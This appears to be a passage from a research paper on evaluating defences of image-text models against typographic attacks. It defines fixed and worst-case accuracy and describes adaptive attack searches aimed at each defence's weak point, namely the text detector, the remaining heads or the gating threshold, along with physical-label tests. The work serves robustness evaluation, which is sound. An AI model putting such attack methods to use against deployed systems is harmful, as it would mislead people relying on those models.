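$$A_{\text{fixed}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i \oplus t_i) = y_i], \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{t \in T_i} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i \oplus t) = y_i]$$

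Here $t_i$ is the single text used in the fixed test, $T_i$ is the set of texts the tester allows for picture $i$, and each bracket is again 1 if true and 0 if not. A picture counts towards $A_{\text{worst}}$ only if the model names the object with every text in $T_i$.

Suppose each of ten texts misleads the model on 10% of the pictures, so accuracy with any one text is 90%. If all ten mislead it on the same pictures, the worst-case accuracy is also 90%. If their successes are independent, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The published figures for defended models don't show which case applies.

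The tester would have to limit the wording, size and position of the text, and check that people can still name the object. Running the same search with illegible shapes of the same size would show how many errors come from covering the picture rather than from the model reading the text. The tester would also need to run a search against the undefended model, with the same number of attempts. Trying the texts from that search on the defended model, and comparing the results with those of a new search against the defence, would show how much the attacker gains by adapting.

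For an attacker with query access, the evaluation should plot accuracy after 1, 10, 100 and more attempts per picture. If accuracy is still falling at the end, the search was too short. For an attacker with full access, the test has to target whatever the defence depends on: the text detector for blurring and QuISE, the remaining heads for Dyslexify, and the threshold for gated head removal.

Athalye and colleagues list signs of a faulty attack that also apply here. An attacker with full access to the model should do at least as well as one who can only send queries, and allowing larger changes to the image should make attacks more successful. If either is not true, the attack probably needs improvement, and the defence may be weaker than it looks.

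The defence must keep the same settings throughout, so that clean accuracy, reading ability and worst-case accuracy are all measured on the same model. Measuring the text confusion rate would show whether the written words cause the errors. Finally, the testers could write the most successful texts on real labels, attach the labels to objects and photograph them to see whether the attacks still work in the physical world.
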